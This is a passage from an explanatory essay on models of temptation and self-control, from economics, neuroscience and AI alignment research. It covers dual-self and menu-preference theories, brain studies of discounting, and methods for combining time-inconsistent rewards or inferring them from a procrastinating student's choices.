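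Now suppose she can make a binding choice a day early. Neither option gives the short-run self anything that day, so the long-run self has no temptation to resist. It chooses work whatever λ is, because work is worth 8.1 and the alternative 7.2. An experimenter would see the same reversal that present bias produces. But this student never goes to bed wrongly expecting to work in the morning, because her long-run self foresees what it will choose. The model would need to add a mistaken belief to represent someone who keeps expecting to follow plans that she then abandons.

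Fudenberg and Levine's model also leaves less room for Ainslie's personal rules, under which the student's expectations of herself determine whether she works or plays. The long-run self solves a single maximisation problem, which normally has one solution in Fudenberg and Levine's economic applications. At λ = 0.2 the student plays every day, whatever she resolves to do. Fudenberg and Levine consider the single solution an advantage if the model explains the facts equally well. But if Ainslie is right about lapses, the model leaves out something important.

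The cost of self-control changes behaviour even when a person mostly resists temptation. Fudenberg and Levine consider someone who divides her wealth each period between spending and saving, and whose enjoyment is the logarithm of what she spends. She saves a fraction δ/(1 + λ(1 − δ)) of her wealth, where δ is her discount factor and λ sets the cost of self-control. With δ at 0.9, she saves 90% when λ is 0 but 82% when λ is 1, because spending a little more reduces the cost of denying herself the rest.

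She can do better by deciding how much to spend in a place where there is nothing to buy. In a second version of the savings problem, she first visits a bank, takes out only the cash she wants to spend, and then goes to a nightclub. Her short-run self spends all the cash, as her long-run self intended, so she saves the full 90% without any self-control. The model predicts that she will spend all of a small, unexpected cash win, but save most of the same sum if it arrives in her bank account.

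This separation of pocket cash from wealth would also explain why people turn down a coin toss to lose 100 dollars or win 105, yet would accept far larger bets on good terms. They judge the small bet against the cash they carry, say 300 dollars, and the large one against their savings, say 300,000 dollars. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that quasi-hyperbolic discounting makes the same predictions once it includes the same bank and nightclub, so this behaviour doesn't favour either model.

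When work is a single task that the student can do on any day, self-control costs also cause delay. Suppose her enjoyment of play varies with the weather. She does the task on the first day when play is worth less than some cutoff. A higher λ lowers the cutoff, so she waits longer on average. If every day were the same, she would do the task at once or never, whereas sophisticated people with present bias can plan to act after a fixed delay. Fudenberg and Levine find this pattern artificial, but they knew of no experiment that had looked for it.

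More direct evidence for a cost of self-control comes from a 1999 experiment by Shiv and Fedorikhin, which Fudenberg and Levine discuss. Participants memorised a two-digit or seven-digit number, then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. When the real desserts were in front of them, 63% of those memorising seven digits chose cake, compared with 41% of those memorising two. When the desserts were shown in photographs, the shares were 45% and 42%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Memorising digits does not change when the pleasures of cake or the benefits of fruit arrive, so a fixed discount function cannot explain the result. The dual-self model can, if mental effort raises this cost. A quasi-hyperbolic model could also fit the result if β fell when people were distracted, though Fudenberg and Levine think this less natural.

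Because the short-run self is completely indifferent to the future, the model's predictions depend on how the modeler divides up time, even when shorter periods add no new decisions. A game that starts this evening tempts the student all afternoon if a period lasts a day, but only when it is about to start if a period lasts an hour. In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) show that this problem disappears when the short-run self gives some weight to the near future.

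### Temptation with a single decision-maker

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, show that a person can suffer from temptation without having a second self. They ask how she ranks menus, meaning the sets of options from which she will later choose. Each option x has a commitment utility u(x), which is its worth to her when it is the only thing on offer, and a temptation utility v(x), which is its pull. A menu A is worth

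U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

with both maxima taken over everything on the menu. She chooses the option with the highest u + v. If another option has more pull than the one she chooses, the difference in v is her cost of self-control.

Suppose she chooses a restaurant in the morning and eats there at lunchtime. Salad has a u of 5 and a v of 0. A burger has a u of 3 and a v that depends on the restaurant.

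| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Worth of the menu | She eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 5 | 0 | 5 | Salad |
| Salad, and a burger with v = 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Salad |
| Salad, and a burger with v = 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 | Burger |
| Only the burger with v = 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 | Burger |

The mildly tempting burger lowers the menu's worth by 1 even though she does not eat it, because she has to resist it. The very tempting one lowers the menu's worth by 2, the difference in worth between a salad and a burger. She gives in once the burger's v exceeds 2, and making the burger more tempting after that does not lower the menu's worth any further.

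This person wants fewer options but is consistent over time. At lunchtime, with the very tempting burger on the menu, eating it is worth 3 + 4 − 4 = 3 to her and eating the salad is worth 5 + 0 − 4 = 1. She makes the same calculation in the morning and agrees that, given this menu, she should eat the burger because resisting it would be too unpleasant. She would just prefer a menu without the burger. In a model of changing preferences, her morning self would want her to order the salad from the same menu.

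Gul and Pesendorfer conclude that removing an unwanted temptation makes a person better off if their preferences stay the same. If their preferences change instead, removing the burger helps the morning self but harms the lunchtime self, so an observer has to choose which self to favor.

Gul and Pesendorfer prove that the formula holds exactly when a person's preferences over menus satisfy three standard conditions from expected utility theory and a fourth called set betweenness. Set betweenness means that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then a menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. An observer can therefore learn about temptation from the menus a person picks, without assuming anything about selves. The dual-self model with its simple penalty for resisting temptation fits the same formula. For the student at λ = 0.1, u is 8 for play and 9 for work,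 while v is 0.8 for play and 0 for work. Her menu is worth 9 − 0.8 = 8.2, as before.

Some plausible temptations violate set betweenness, as Gul and Pesendorfer themselves point out. Suppose a dieter knows she will crave either burgers or ice cream at lunch, but not which. A menu of salad and burgers tempts her half the time, and so does a menu of salad and ice cream. A menu with all three tempts her every time, so it can be worse than either of the others. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue for reasons like this that set betweenness excludes too much.

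The formula also implies that adding a third option never changes her choice between two others, since she always ranks options by u + v. An example from Dekel and his co-authors, which Fudenberg and Levine discuss, casts doubt on this. A dieter chooses broccoli over frozen yogurt, but when ice cream is also available, she chooses yogurt as a compromise. This makes sense if each additional unit of resistance costs more than the last. Let u be 6 for broccoli, 4 for yogurt and 0 for ice cream, let v be 0, 1 and 2 respectively, and let the cost of resisting be the square of the gap in v between the most tempting option and the one she chooses. Without ice cream, broccoli is worth 6 − 1 = 5 and yogurt is worth 4. With ice cream, broccoli is worth 6 − 4 = 2 and yogurt is worth 4 − 1 = 3.

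Noor and Takeoka (2009), in *Uphill Self-Control*, develop a general theory of such rising costs. The theory keeps set betweenness but drops one of the standard conditions. With rising costs, however, the observer has to estimate the shape of a cost curve as well as u and v.

### Who would pay to have fewer options

All these models except the naive version of present bias can explain why someone would lock the games away, but they make different predictions about who would do it. The table shows how much the student gains, judged the day before, if someone removes the option to play. For each model, it includes one setting at which she would otherwise play and one at which she would work anyway.

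| Model | She would otherwise play | She would work anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias, naive | 0 (β = 0.75) | 0 (β = 0.95) |
| Present bias, sophisticated | 0.68 (β = 0.75) | 0 (β = 0.95) |
| Dual-self or temptation | 0.90 (λ = 0.2) | 0.72 (λ = 0.1) |

The theories differ in the last column. With present bias, a student who knows she will work has no reason to remove the games. If resisting them takes effort, she does have a reason, because removing them would spare her that effort. She also has a reason in the planner-doer model, because guilt reduces her enjoyment even when it succeeds in keeping her working.

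Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin measured demand for commitment in a field experiment in the Philippines, reported in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a bank and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that barred withdrawals until a date or balance they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, and 202 people (28.4%) opened one. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed present bias were more likely to open an account. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in the control group.

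The experiment shows that a sizeable minority wanted a restriction that standard theory gives them no reason to want, but it does not show why. Without the restriction, a client might expect to spend the money, or to save it but dislike the struggle. She might also want an excuse to refuse relatives who ask for loans. The 72% who declined were not necessarily all naive, since some may have had no trouble saving or may have needed the money within reach.

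*Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices* (2018), by Séverine Toussaert, reports a laboratory experiment that comes closer to the question in the last column. Participants did a tedious task, and the temptation was to read a story instead of working. They first ranked menus with and without access to the story. A random draw then decided which menu each person got, so some people who had asked for no access faced the temptation anyway. Between a quarter and a third of participants ranked the menus as Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts a person with self-control would. Nearly all of those in this group who were given access to the story resisted reading it, as they had expected.

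Sophisticated present bias does not predict this group, because people who are sure they will resist gain nothing from the restriction. The result is good evidence that some people dislike having to resist temptation, at least when the temptation is small and the session is short. It does not rule out present bias combined with a little self-doubt, because a person who thought she had a slight chance of giving in might also prefer to remove the story.

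### Two systems in the brain

The planner and the doer need not correspond to anything physical. Fudenberg and Levine say their model could equally describe a single self whose behaviour results from two interacting subsystems. They nevertheless cite brain imaging to support it, particularly a 2004 study by Samuel McClure, David Laibson and colleagues, *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards*. According to the review *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, this was the first neuroimaging study of choices between sooner and later rewards.

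McClure and colleagues scanned people's brains while they chose between smaller, sooner and larger, later sums of money. Parts of the limbic system, a set of regions closely connected to dopamine neurons, were more active when one of the options was available immediately. Areas in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active regardless of the delay. When the prefrontal and parietal areas were more active relative to the limbic ones, people tended to choose the later reward. The researchers concluded that there was an impatient system and a patient one, much like the β and δ of the quasi-hyperbolic model.

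People value an immediate reward more than the same reward later, so a single system that tracked overall value would also respond more strongly when an immediate option was present. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this possibility in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice* (2007). They offered ten participants a choice between a fixed immediate sum and a larger delayed one, varying only the delayed offer. They used each person's choices to estimate how steeply that person discounted delayed rewards, and so how much each delayed offer was worth to them. Activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with that value.

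These regions overlap with McClure's impatient system, yet their activity matched the person's own discounting of delayed money. That should not have happened if the regions responded only to immediate rewards, or discounted much more steeply than the person did. A later study, *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity*, supports the same conclusion. In adolescents, the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was more active when they chose the larger, later reward than when they chose the smaller, sooner one.

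Kable and Glimcher's result is strong evidence against a simple division in which one set of brain regions values immediate rewards and another values delayed ones, but it does not rule out every kind of dual process. One region might compute the value of an option while others influence that computation or restrain the resulting action. A scan that finds a signal matching the final value would not show how the brain arrived at it. The experiment also used money, for which present bias is weakest, and scans record only correlations. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, published in 2012, reports that there is no agreement on what each region contributes to such choices.

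Recordings from single neurons suggest many time horizons instead of two. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, recorded dopamine neurons in mice during two tasks. These neurons signal prediction errors, the differences between the reward an animal expects and what it gets. The researchers estimated a discount factor for each neuron by comparing its responses to cues that predicted rewards after different delays. The factors varied widely, and a neuron that discounted steeply in one task tended to do so in the other, which suggests that the discount factor is a stable property of the cell.

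In a companion paper in the same issue of *Nature*, *A Multidimensional Distributional Map of Future Reward in Dopamine Neurons*, Margarida Sousa and colleagues also found that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how they discount and in how they respond to the size of a reward. They could estimate the size and timing of an upcoming reward from the first 450 milliseconds of the neurons' combined response to a cue. Monkeys may have a similar arrangement. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* describes one dopamine neuron whose activity fitted a discount factor of 0.66 and another that responded only to immediate reward.

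Masset and colleagues suggest that such a mixture of discount factors could explain why people and animals often do not discount exponentially. The recordings offer less support for a planner and a doer. They come from animals waiting seconds for a reward, whereas the student's conflict lasts days. They also give no evidence of two groups of neurons that favor different actions, with a cost to restraint, and they do not establish that an animal's choices depend on the differences between neurons. In an account by Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology, Masset says the next step is to understand how the brain uses this machinery in real decisions.

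## Combining the two rewards into one consistent objective

A machine that plans for the student over many days needs a single objective that ranks her options the same way on Monday as on Tuesday. Her own preferences don't provide one, because she adds up her two rewards again every morning and so keeps putting off work. Armstrong considers three methods of fixing this and finds none of them ideal. He gives no numerical example, but the student's case can illustrate each method. As before, play gives her a reward of 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives her 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9.

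### Armstrong's three repairs

The most obvious fix is to freeze today's reward function and apply it on every later day. The student then becomes the resolute agent described earlier, who plays once and works from then on. This gives a value of 3.20.

Armstrong objects that freezing almost destroys one of her two sources of reward. Seen from today, short-term reward t days ahead has (0.5/0.9)ᵗ times the weight of long-term reward. (His post inverts the fraction.) That is 56% after one day, 5% after five and 0.3% after ten. For the frozen objective to rank play above an ordinary day of work on the tenth day, play would have to give her a reward of 107 instead of 0.5. She would therefore spend that day in the library even if an old friend came to visit.

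Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, commented under Armstrong's post that freezing seems correct "by definition". If an agent that follows a reward function R has to design a new agent, a design that also follows R will usually score best by R. This explains well what the student would build today, but she would reason the same way on any other day and build a different machine each time. A machine built on Monday would play that day and work from Tuesday, whereas one built on Sunday would already be working on Monday. Kosoy assumes an agent with one function R, but the student has each function for only a day. If someone else designs the machine, the argument gives no reason to copy one day's function over another's.

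Another repair gives both rewards the same discount factor, γ. Playing forever is then worth 0.5/(1 − γ) and working forever 0.3/(1 − γ), so the student plays forever whatever γ is. She is now consistent, but she no longer even intends to work. As Armstrong points out, this repair greatly magnifies the long-term importance of short-term reward. When the same choice comes up every day, a common discount factor always favours the option that gives more on the day itself, which for a procrastinator is play.

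Choosing the common factor more carefully does not help. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) proves that the geometric mean is the only way to merge several people's discount factors that meets three conditions, including time consistency and respect for unanimous preferences about single dated rewards. The geometric mean of 0.5 and 0.9 is 0.67, and with that factor the student still plays forever. The theorem also assumes that people disagree only about discounting, but the student's two rewards come from different activities.

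The last repair starts from how a person sees her short-term pleasures. If she regards them as sins, she may want to be rid of them, and freezing will do that. If she regards them as quirks or indulgences, she may want about as much of them as she has now, or slightly less. Armstrong suggests observing what she does in "typical" circumstances and writing a new reward function that reproduces this behaviour more efficiently.

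The student typically plays every day, so a faithful copy of her behaviour would also play every day. The repair works only if the designer defines "typical" differently. Suppose that until recently she could play only on Sundays and worked the other six days. A reward function based on those weeks would still keep one day in seven for play, even though games are now always available. Her original sum, calculated from a day of play, gives that life a value of 2.93, close to the 3.00 for endless work. This result is attractive, but it depends on the designer's decision to treat the weeks with few games as typical.

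### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis asks whether any rule could combine such rewards consistently. He proves that no rule meets all of the following conditions:

- **Coherence.** Each part of the person, and the person as a whole, ranks plans and gambles between plans without contradiction. Mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison does not reverse it, and small enough changes in probability do not overturn a strict preference. These are the standard axioms of expected utility theory.
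- **Dynamic consistency.** She prefers one continuation to another before taking an action if and only if she still prefers it afterwards.
- **Pareto indifference.** If both parts are indifferent between two plans, so is the whole person.
- **Technical conditions.** The rule has to work for any coherent parts, whatever their discount factors, and each part has to make some difference to the whole.

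The proof combines two known results. The first, a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, is that coherence and Pareto indifference imply that the person's total value is a weighted sum of the values of her parts, with fixed weights. The second is that coherence and dynamic consistency imply that each value, including the total, equals today's reward plus a discount factor times tomorrow's value.

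When two plans begin with the same action today, today's rewards cancel out in the comparison. Measured tomorrow, the plans differ by Dₚ in play value and D_w in work value. Discounting each part and then adding them with weights wₚ and w_w gives a difference today of wₚγₚDₚ + w_wγ_wD_w. Adding first and then discounting the total by an overall factor γ gives γ(wₚDₚ + w_wD_w). These two expressions must be equal for every pair of plans.

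The student's numbers show that the two rewards cannot be combined into one consistent objective. Each row of the table compares two plans for tomorrow and the day after, followed by the same activities.

| Plans | Difference in play value | Difference in work value | Overall γ must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin between work and play, then work; or work, then play | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 | 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12 | 0.9 |
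| Play, then work; or work with probability 0.9 and otherwise play, then play | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.27 − 0.27 = 0 | 0.5 |

In the top row only work value differs, so the total has to shrink at the rate for work. In the bottom row only play value differs, so the total has to shrink at the rate for play. Pitis constructs such pairs for any two conflicting objectives and concludes that their discount factors must be equal.

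Economists had already found this conflict in groups. *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) shows that a group's preferences can respect unanimity, be independent of history, stay consistent over time and be stationary only if everyone has the same constant discount rate. Jackson and Yariv, in *Collective Time Preferences*, find that when discount factors differ, only a dictator can satisfy both unanimity and time consistency, even if everyone enjoys the same things. They infer that a single decision-maker with several "personalities" must be inconsistent over time. Their article *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) adds that voting does not help, because non-dictatorial votes can cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

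### Which assumption to give up

Giving up dynamic consistency leaves the student as she was, ignoring one of her rewards means the other alone determines her choices, and requiring equal discount factors makes her play forever. According to *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024), the economists Feng and Ke weaken the Pareto condition instead.

*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) relaxes the requirement that the combined preference take the form of expected discounted utility. The combined preference can then average several discount rates and remain stationary without a dictator. But the result applies to gambles over when a reward will arrive, while the student has to choose between streams of two different rewards.

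Pitis gives up the assumption, which appears in none of his axioms, that preferences ignore the past. Millner and Heal (2015), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, explain why this can work by separating two properties that people often confuse. A planner is time consistent if a plan that is best at one date remains best at all later dates. Her preferences are time invariant if they stay the same when every date in the problem shifts by the same amount. An exponential discounter with one reward has both properties, so that case doesn't show the difference between them. With the frozen objective, the student is time consistent, but her preferences are not time invariant because she ranks play above work on the first day and below it on the second.

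*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) likewise objects that the impossibility results for groups hold fixed the weights on a group's members and the consumption they share, though a group could adjust both. The student can adjust only the weights, since both of her rewards depend on the same choice each day.

### Weights that shrink at different rates

Pitis proves that a consistent combination exists if the weight on each objective is multiplied by that objective's own discount factor at every step. The student starts with a weight of 1 on each reward, and after one day the weight is 0.5 on play and 0.9 on work. Play now counts for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work for 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so she turns to work.

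These are the values she gave the second day at the outset, and later days match in the same way. With fixed discount factors, this is therefore the same as Armstrong's freezing. The theorem shows that freezing is essentially the only consistent option, because the conditions determine the ratio of the weights at every step.

The overall discount factor can still be chosen freely, and Pitis calls this choice a normative question, suggesting the highest individual factor as one possibility. With an overall factor of 0.9, the student's reward for a day of work is always 0.3, while her reward for a day of play falls from 0.50 to 0.28 to 0.15 on successive days. The reward is no longer Markovian, because it depends on the day as well as on the current state and action.

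The combined reward depends on history, but the machine needs to track only one extra number per objective, the running product of that objective's discount factors divided by the overall discount factors. It updates each number with one multiplication per step. If the machine treats these numbers as part of the current state, the reward becomes Markovian again and standard learning methods apply. In general, a reward that depends on history could require a record of everything that has happened, and the number of possible records grows exponentially with time.

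The student's discount factors never change, so a count of the days is enough to set the weights on work and play. If she is called in to work on the first day, she does not get her day of play on the second, because the weight on play has fallen anyway. Pitis introduces the idea as a way to avoid rewarding repeated play, but in this case the weights depend only on how much time has passed.

Two papers from 2026 develop this point about memory. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to a machine that serves several people with different discount factors and maximises the sum of their discounted rewards. In its example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them 3 million dollars a year. They can expand it at a one-off cost of 1 million each, after which each earns 6 million a year. Alice, whose discount factor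 is 2/3, would expand at once, while Bob, whose discount factor is 1/3, never would. Their combined discounted reward is 13.0 million if they expand immediately, 14.1 million if they wait two years and 13.5 million if they never expand.

No fixed rule for the unexpanded hotel can produce a wait of exactly two years. Choosing at random each year can raise the total to 13.7, still below the best. Bahmani and colleagues prove that a machine with a step counter can always achieve the optimum, and that after some finite time it should do what the most patient person wants, using the others' preferences to break ties. It can find this plan efficiently if the discount factors are not too close together. Finding a good rule without memory is harder. Even deciding whether one reaches a given total is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

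The optimum in the hotel example depends on the starting date, as it does in the student example. If Alice and Bob added up their values again after two years, they would decide to wait another two years.

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, studies the smallest memory needed to represent preferences that may depend on history in any way, over a finite period. He merges two histories if they end in the same situation, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and both conditions still hold after any further step. His axioms include dynamic consistency, so the method would apply to the student only after her preferences were made dynamically consistent. If she then cared only about the future, it would merge all histories of the same length, and only the number of days elapsed would need to be remembered.

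### The first day's hold over later days

This consistency has a drawback, because the objective is fixed by the preferences of the first day. If the student discovers in her third week that she values an occasional day off, the objective won't change to reflect that. Pitis considers this a strong argument against relying on dynamic consistency over long periods, since people's preferences change and nobody should have to keep carrying out their ancestors' wishes.

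Giving every future day positive weight barely helps. With infinitely many days, the weights must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, so a finite run of early days still determines the outcome. The opposite approach ignores dates and chooses the fixed habit with the highest average value, which for the student is endless work, at 3.00. But this needlessly gives up play on the first day, which would give her an extra 0.2 that day without making her later selves worse off.

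Pitis therefore proposes two compromises. In one, N-step commitment, the agent follows the shrinking weights for N steps and then resets them. If N is 30, the student plays every thirtieth day and works on the others. At the start of each period, this plan is worth 3.19 to her, almost as much as the frozen plan's 3.20. If N is 7, she plays once a week, as in the earlier example, and if N is 1, she plays every day. Judged from the start of a period, her plan is better than endless work when N is at least nine.

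Historical discounting phases out old preferences gradually. At each step the agent updates the weight on each objective by the rule

new weight = η × (old weight × γᵢ/γ) + (1 − η) × fresh weight

where γᵢ is the objective's discount factor, γ is the overall one, and the fresh weight reflects what the person wants now. Setting η to 1 freezes the first day's preferences, and setting it to 0 lets each day decide for itself. With the student's original rewards and γ at 0.9, the weight on play settles at (1 − η)/(1 − 5η/9). She eventually works for good if η is above 0.6, and does so after a single day of play if η is above 0.9. The choice of γ now affects her behaviour, because it determines how inherited weights compare with fresh ones.

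Pitis tests the rule on the variant described earlier, in which the student's taste shifts over ten days from ordinary play to occasional play.

| η | What she does | Value to the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
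| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.98, the loss measured by the first day's reward function is only 0.002, because that function gives so little weight to what happens after day 50, when the student's new tastes take over. But her tastes have changed completely by day 10, so she spends another 40 days following a plan she no longer likes. A lower η shortens this wait but allows more procrastination at the start. The table comes from one stylised example, and the theory does not determine the right η.

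Other researchers regard the question as open. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), a paper on machines that allocate resources among many people, lists discounted memory and a rolling window of recent outcomes as possible ways to stop old allocations from governing current ones. It also says a richer theory is needed for people whose time preferences differ.

### Non-linear combinations

All of these proposals use weighted sums, in which a large enough gain in one reward can compensate for any loss in the other. *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) transforms each objective before adding. A strict maximin rule depends only on the worst-performing objective, while the paper's "soft" versions give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring good ones. The most successful version turns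 a value x into ln(x + 1) if x is positive and 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise, so a gain of 3 counts as 1.4 and a loss of 3 as −19.

If the student applies this formula to her total play value and total work value, endless play scores 0.69 and endless work scores 1.39. One day of play followed by work scores 1.71, and two days of play followed by work scores 1.79, the highest of any plan. So she plans two days of play instead of one. If she recalculates each morning, she always plans two more days of play and still never starts work. The formula changes the balance between her rewards, but her plans remain inconsistent over time.

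Transforming the totals before adding them does improve the repair that equalises the discount factors. With both at 0.9, a plain sum makes her play forever, whereas the sum of the transformed totals is highest when she spends 57% of her time playing, with later days counting for less. But non-linear combination can require memory even when the discount factors are equal. To keep to this plan, she has to remember how much of each reward she has already had, because each further day of play adds less to the score than the last. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), another paper by Skalse and Abate, proves that a single Markovian reward cannot in general express non-linear objectives such as maximin.

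The result also depends on when the agent applies the formula. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish between applying it to the reward at each step, to the total for one run, and to the average total over many runs. With a weighted sum, all three lead to the same best policy, but with a non-linear formula they may not. In their example, a company assigns three workers to tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. A large dose in one day, a moderate dose over a month and a small dose over years cause different kinds of harm, so a responsible employer has to limit all three. Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods handle only one timescale at a time. In the student's case, applying the formula to each day's reward separately gives play a score of 0.41 and work 0.26, so with equal discount factors she again plays forever.

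Smith and colleagues tested their functions in four small grid worlds, each with a task to complete and a side effect to avoid. They compared these functions with a plain sum and with an established method that first brings the side effect within a set threshold and then pursues the task. The table shows average scores over 5,000 training episodes, repeated 100 times.

| World | Soft maximin | Plain sum | Threshold |
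|---|---|---|---|
| Carry bottles that break when dropped | 6.54 | 1.48 | 1.81 |
| Carry bottles that do not break | 27.99 | 28.76 | 27.09 |
| Take a shortcut and close the doors behind | 4.38 | −0.47 | 3.87 |
| Push a box aside without trapping it | −10.29 | −14.97 | 10.76 |

The soft maximin agent did much better with breakable bottles and much worse with the box. After training, the best of the new functions and the threshold method performed almost equally well, so the benefit was fewer mistakes during training. The soft maximin agent lost its advantage with breakable bottles when the researchers transformed the rewards instead of the agent's learned estimates of value. It was also sensitive to units. When the researchers multiplied the side-effect penalty by 100, it scored −3.49 with breakable bottles, while the plain sum scored 6.05. The experiments varied the scale and shape of the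 objectives but not how steeply the agent discounted each one, so they are only indirect evidence about a person like the student.

*A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, a later essay by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, suggests using such methods to balance one person's present and predicted priorities. It lists discounting and the choice of a common scale among the unsolved problems. A commenter asked whether this is just ordinary learning with a more complicated objective. That is a fair description if the formula for combining the rewards never changes. The same commenter saw two advantages in keeping the rewards separate: people can inspect them, and can change how they are combined while the machine is running. The student could then raise the weight on play for the week when her friend visits, which a fixed objective would not allow.

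## Inferring both rewards from what a person does

A machine needs the student's two rewards before it can combine them, but she has no written list to give it. Computer scientists try to infer rewards from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's choices and looks for a reward function that would explain them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wanted to model how people and animals learn and to build machines that behave well in a particular domain. They argued that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a list of what someone does in every situation.

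Every such method needs a behavioural model, a rule that connects what a person wants to what she does. The most common one, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that she is rational apart from random slips. She chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(α × value), where α measures how reliable she is. When α is 0 she chooses at random, and when α is large she almost always takes the best option. If two options differ in value by 1 and α is 1, she picks the better one 73% of the time.

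Random slips cancel out over many choices, but when a smoker wants to quit, his lapses are all toward smoking. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that he prefers smoking by 1 unit of reward or prefers abstaining by 1. Under this model, each cigarette multiplies the odds that he prefers smoking by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. After five cigarettes the odds are 148 to 1 in favor of the wrong answer, and each further cigarette raises them.

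### Building the bias into the model

Evans and colleagues keep the random slips but add two systematic sources of error, hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs. Their agent chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(α × EU), where EU is the action's expected utility. This depends on a delay d, the number of steps between the present and the moment of the action:

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(a′; s′, d + 1)

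The first term is the utility of the action, discounted hyperbolically. The second term covers everything that follows. In it, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. When the agent actually acts, d is 0.

In this rule, naive and sophisticated agents differ only in the delay they use to predict their next choice, a′. The naive agent does not foresee its own change of mind, so it uses delay d + 1, as if its later self will still weigh everything from today's standpoint. The sophisticated agent foresees the change and uses delay 0, which is how it will really choose. Both then value the predicted action from today's standpoint.

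Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with people looking for lunch in a small grid of streets. The streets contain a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of the same donut store. Alice heads for the cafe by the shortest road, which passes the more distant donut store, and ends up eating at the donut store. Beth heads for the cafe by a longer road that avoids that store.

A hyperbolic discounter could do either, as this example with invented numbers shows. Let k be 1, and let a donut be worth 10 and the cafe 30, both on arrival.

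| Destination | Steps away | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut store | 3 | 10/4 = 2.50 |
| Farther donut store | 4 | 10/5 = 2.00 |
| Cafe by the short road | 7 | 30/8 = 3.75 |
| Cafe by the long road | 9 | 30/10 = 3.00 |

Alice, who is naive, sets off for the cafe by the short road. At the door of the farther donut store, a donut is worth 10 and the cafe, three steps further on, is worth 30/4 = 7.5, so she goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, knows that on the short road she would end up at the donut store, for a value of 2.00, so she takes the long road, which has a value of 3.00.

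An observer can work backwards from Alice's route to how much she values the cafe. If it were worth less than 20 to her, she would have gone straight to the nearer donut store, and if it were worth more than 40, she would have walked past the farther one. So she values the cafe at between two and four times as much as a donut, even though she ate the donut. By the same reasoning, Beth values the cafe at between 25 and 40, because above 40 she could have taken the short road without stopping for a donut. An observer who assumes that people's only mistakes are random cannot explain Alice well, because she would have gone to the nearer store if she had wanted a donut and kept walking if she had wanted the cafe.

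In practice the observer does not know k, or whether the person is naive. Evans and colleagues' program therefore jointly infers the utilities, the person's beliefs about which places are open, her type (consistent, naive or sophisticated), k and α. It starts with every value in a fixed range equally likely, then weights each combination of values by how probable that combination makes the observed walk. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so the program can represent a meal that is tempting at first and less good afterwards.

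The program often finds several explanations. If the noodle shop is closed but Beth may not know it, she may have taken the long walk to get noodles. Her detour also makes the estimates of k and the cafe's utility depend on each other, because a high value for the cafe fits her behaviour only if she discounts steeply enough that she might give in.

The program can also infer that a person prefers the option she chooses less often. Over three walks, one person ate at the donut store twice and at the cafe once, taking Beth's long road to the cafe. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe, and this probability rose when Evans and colleagues assigned a lower prior probability to very noisy choice. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred that the person prefers donuts and treated the cafe trip as a random error.

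### Comparing the program with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested whether people would draw the same conclusions. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw Alice's walk or Beth's, after two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above explanations such as a wish for variety.

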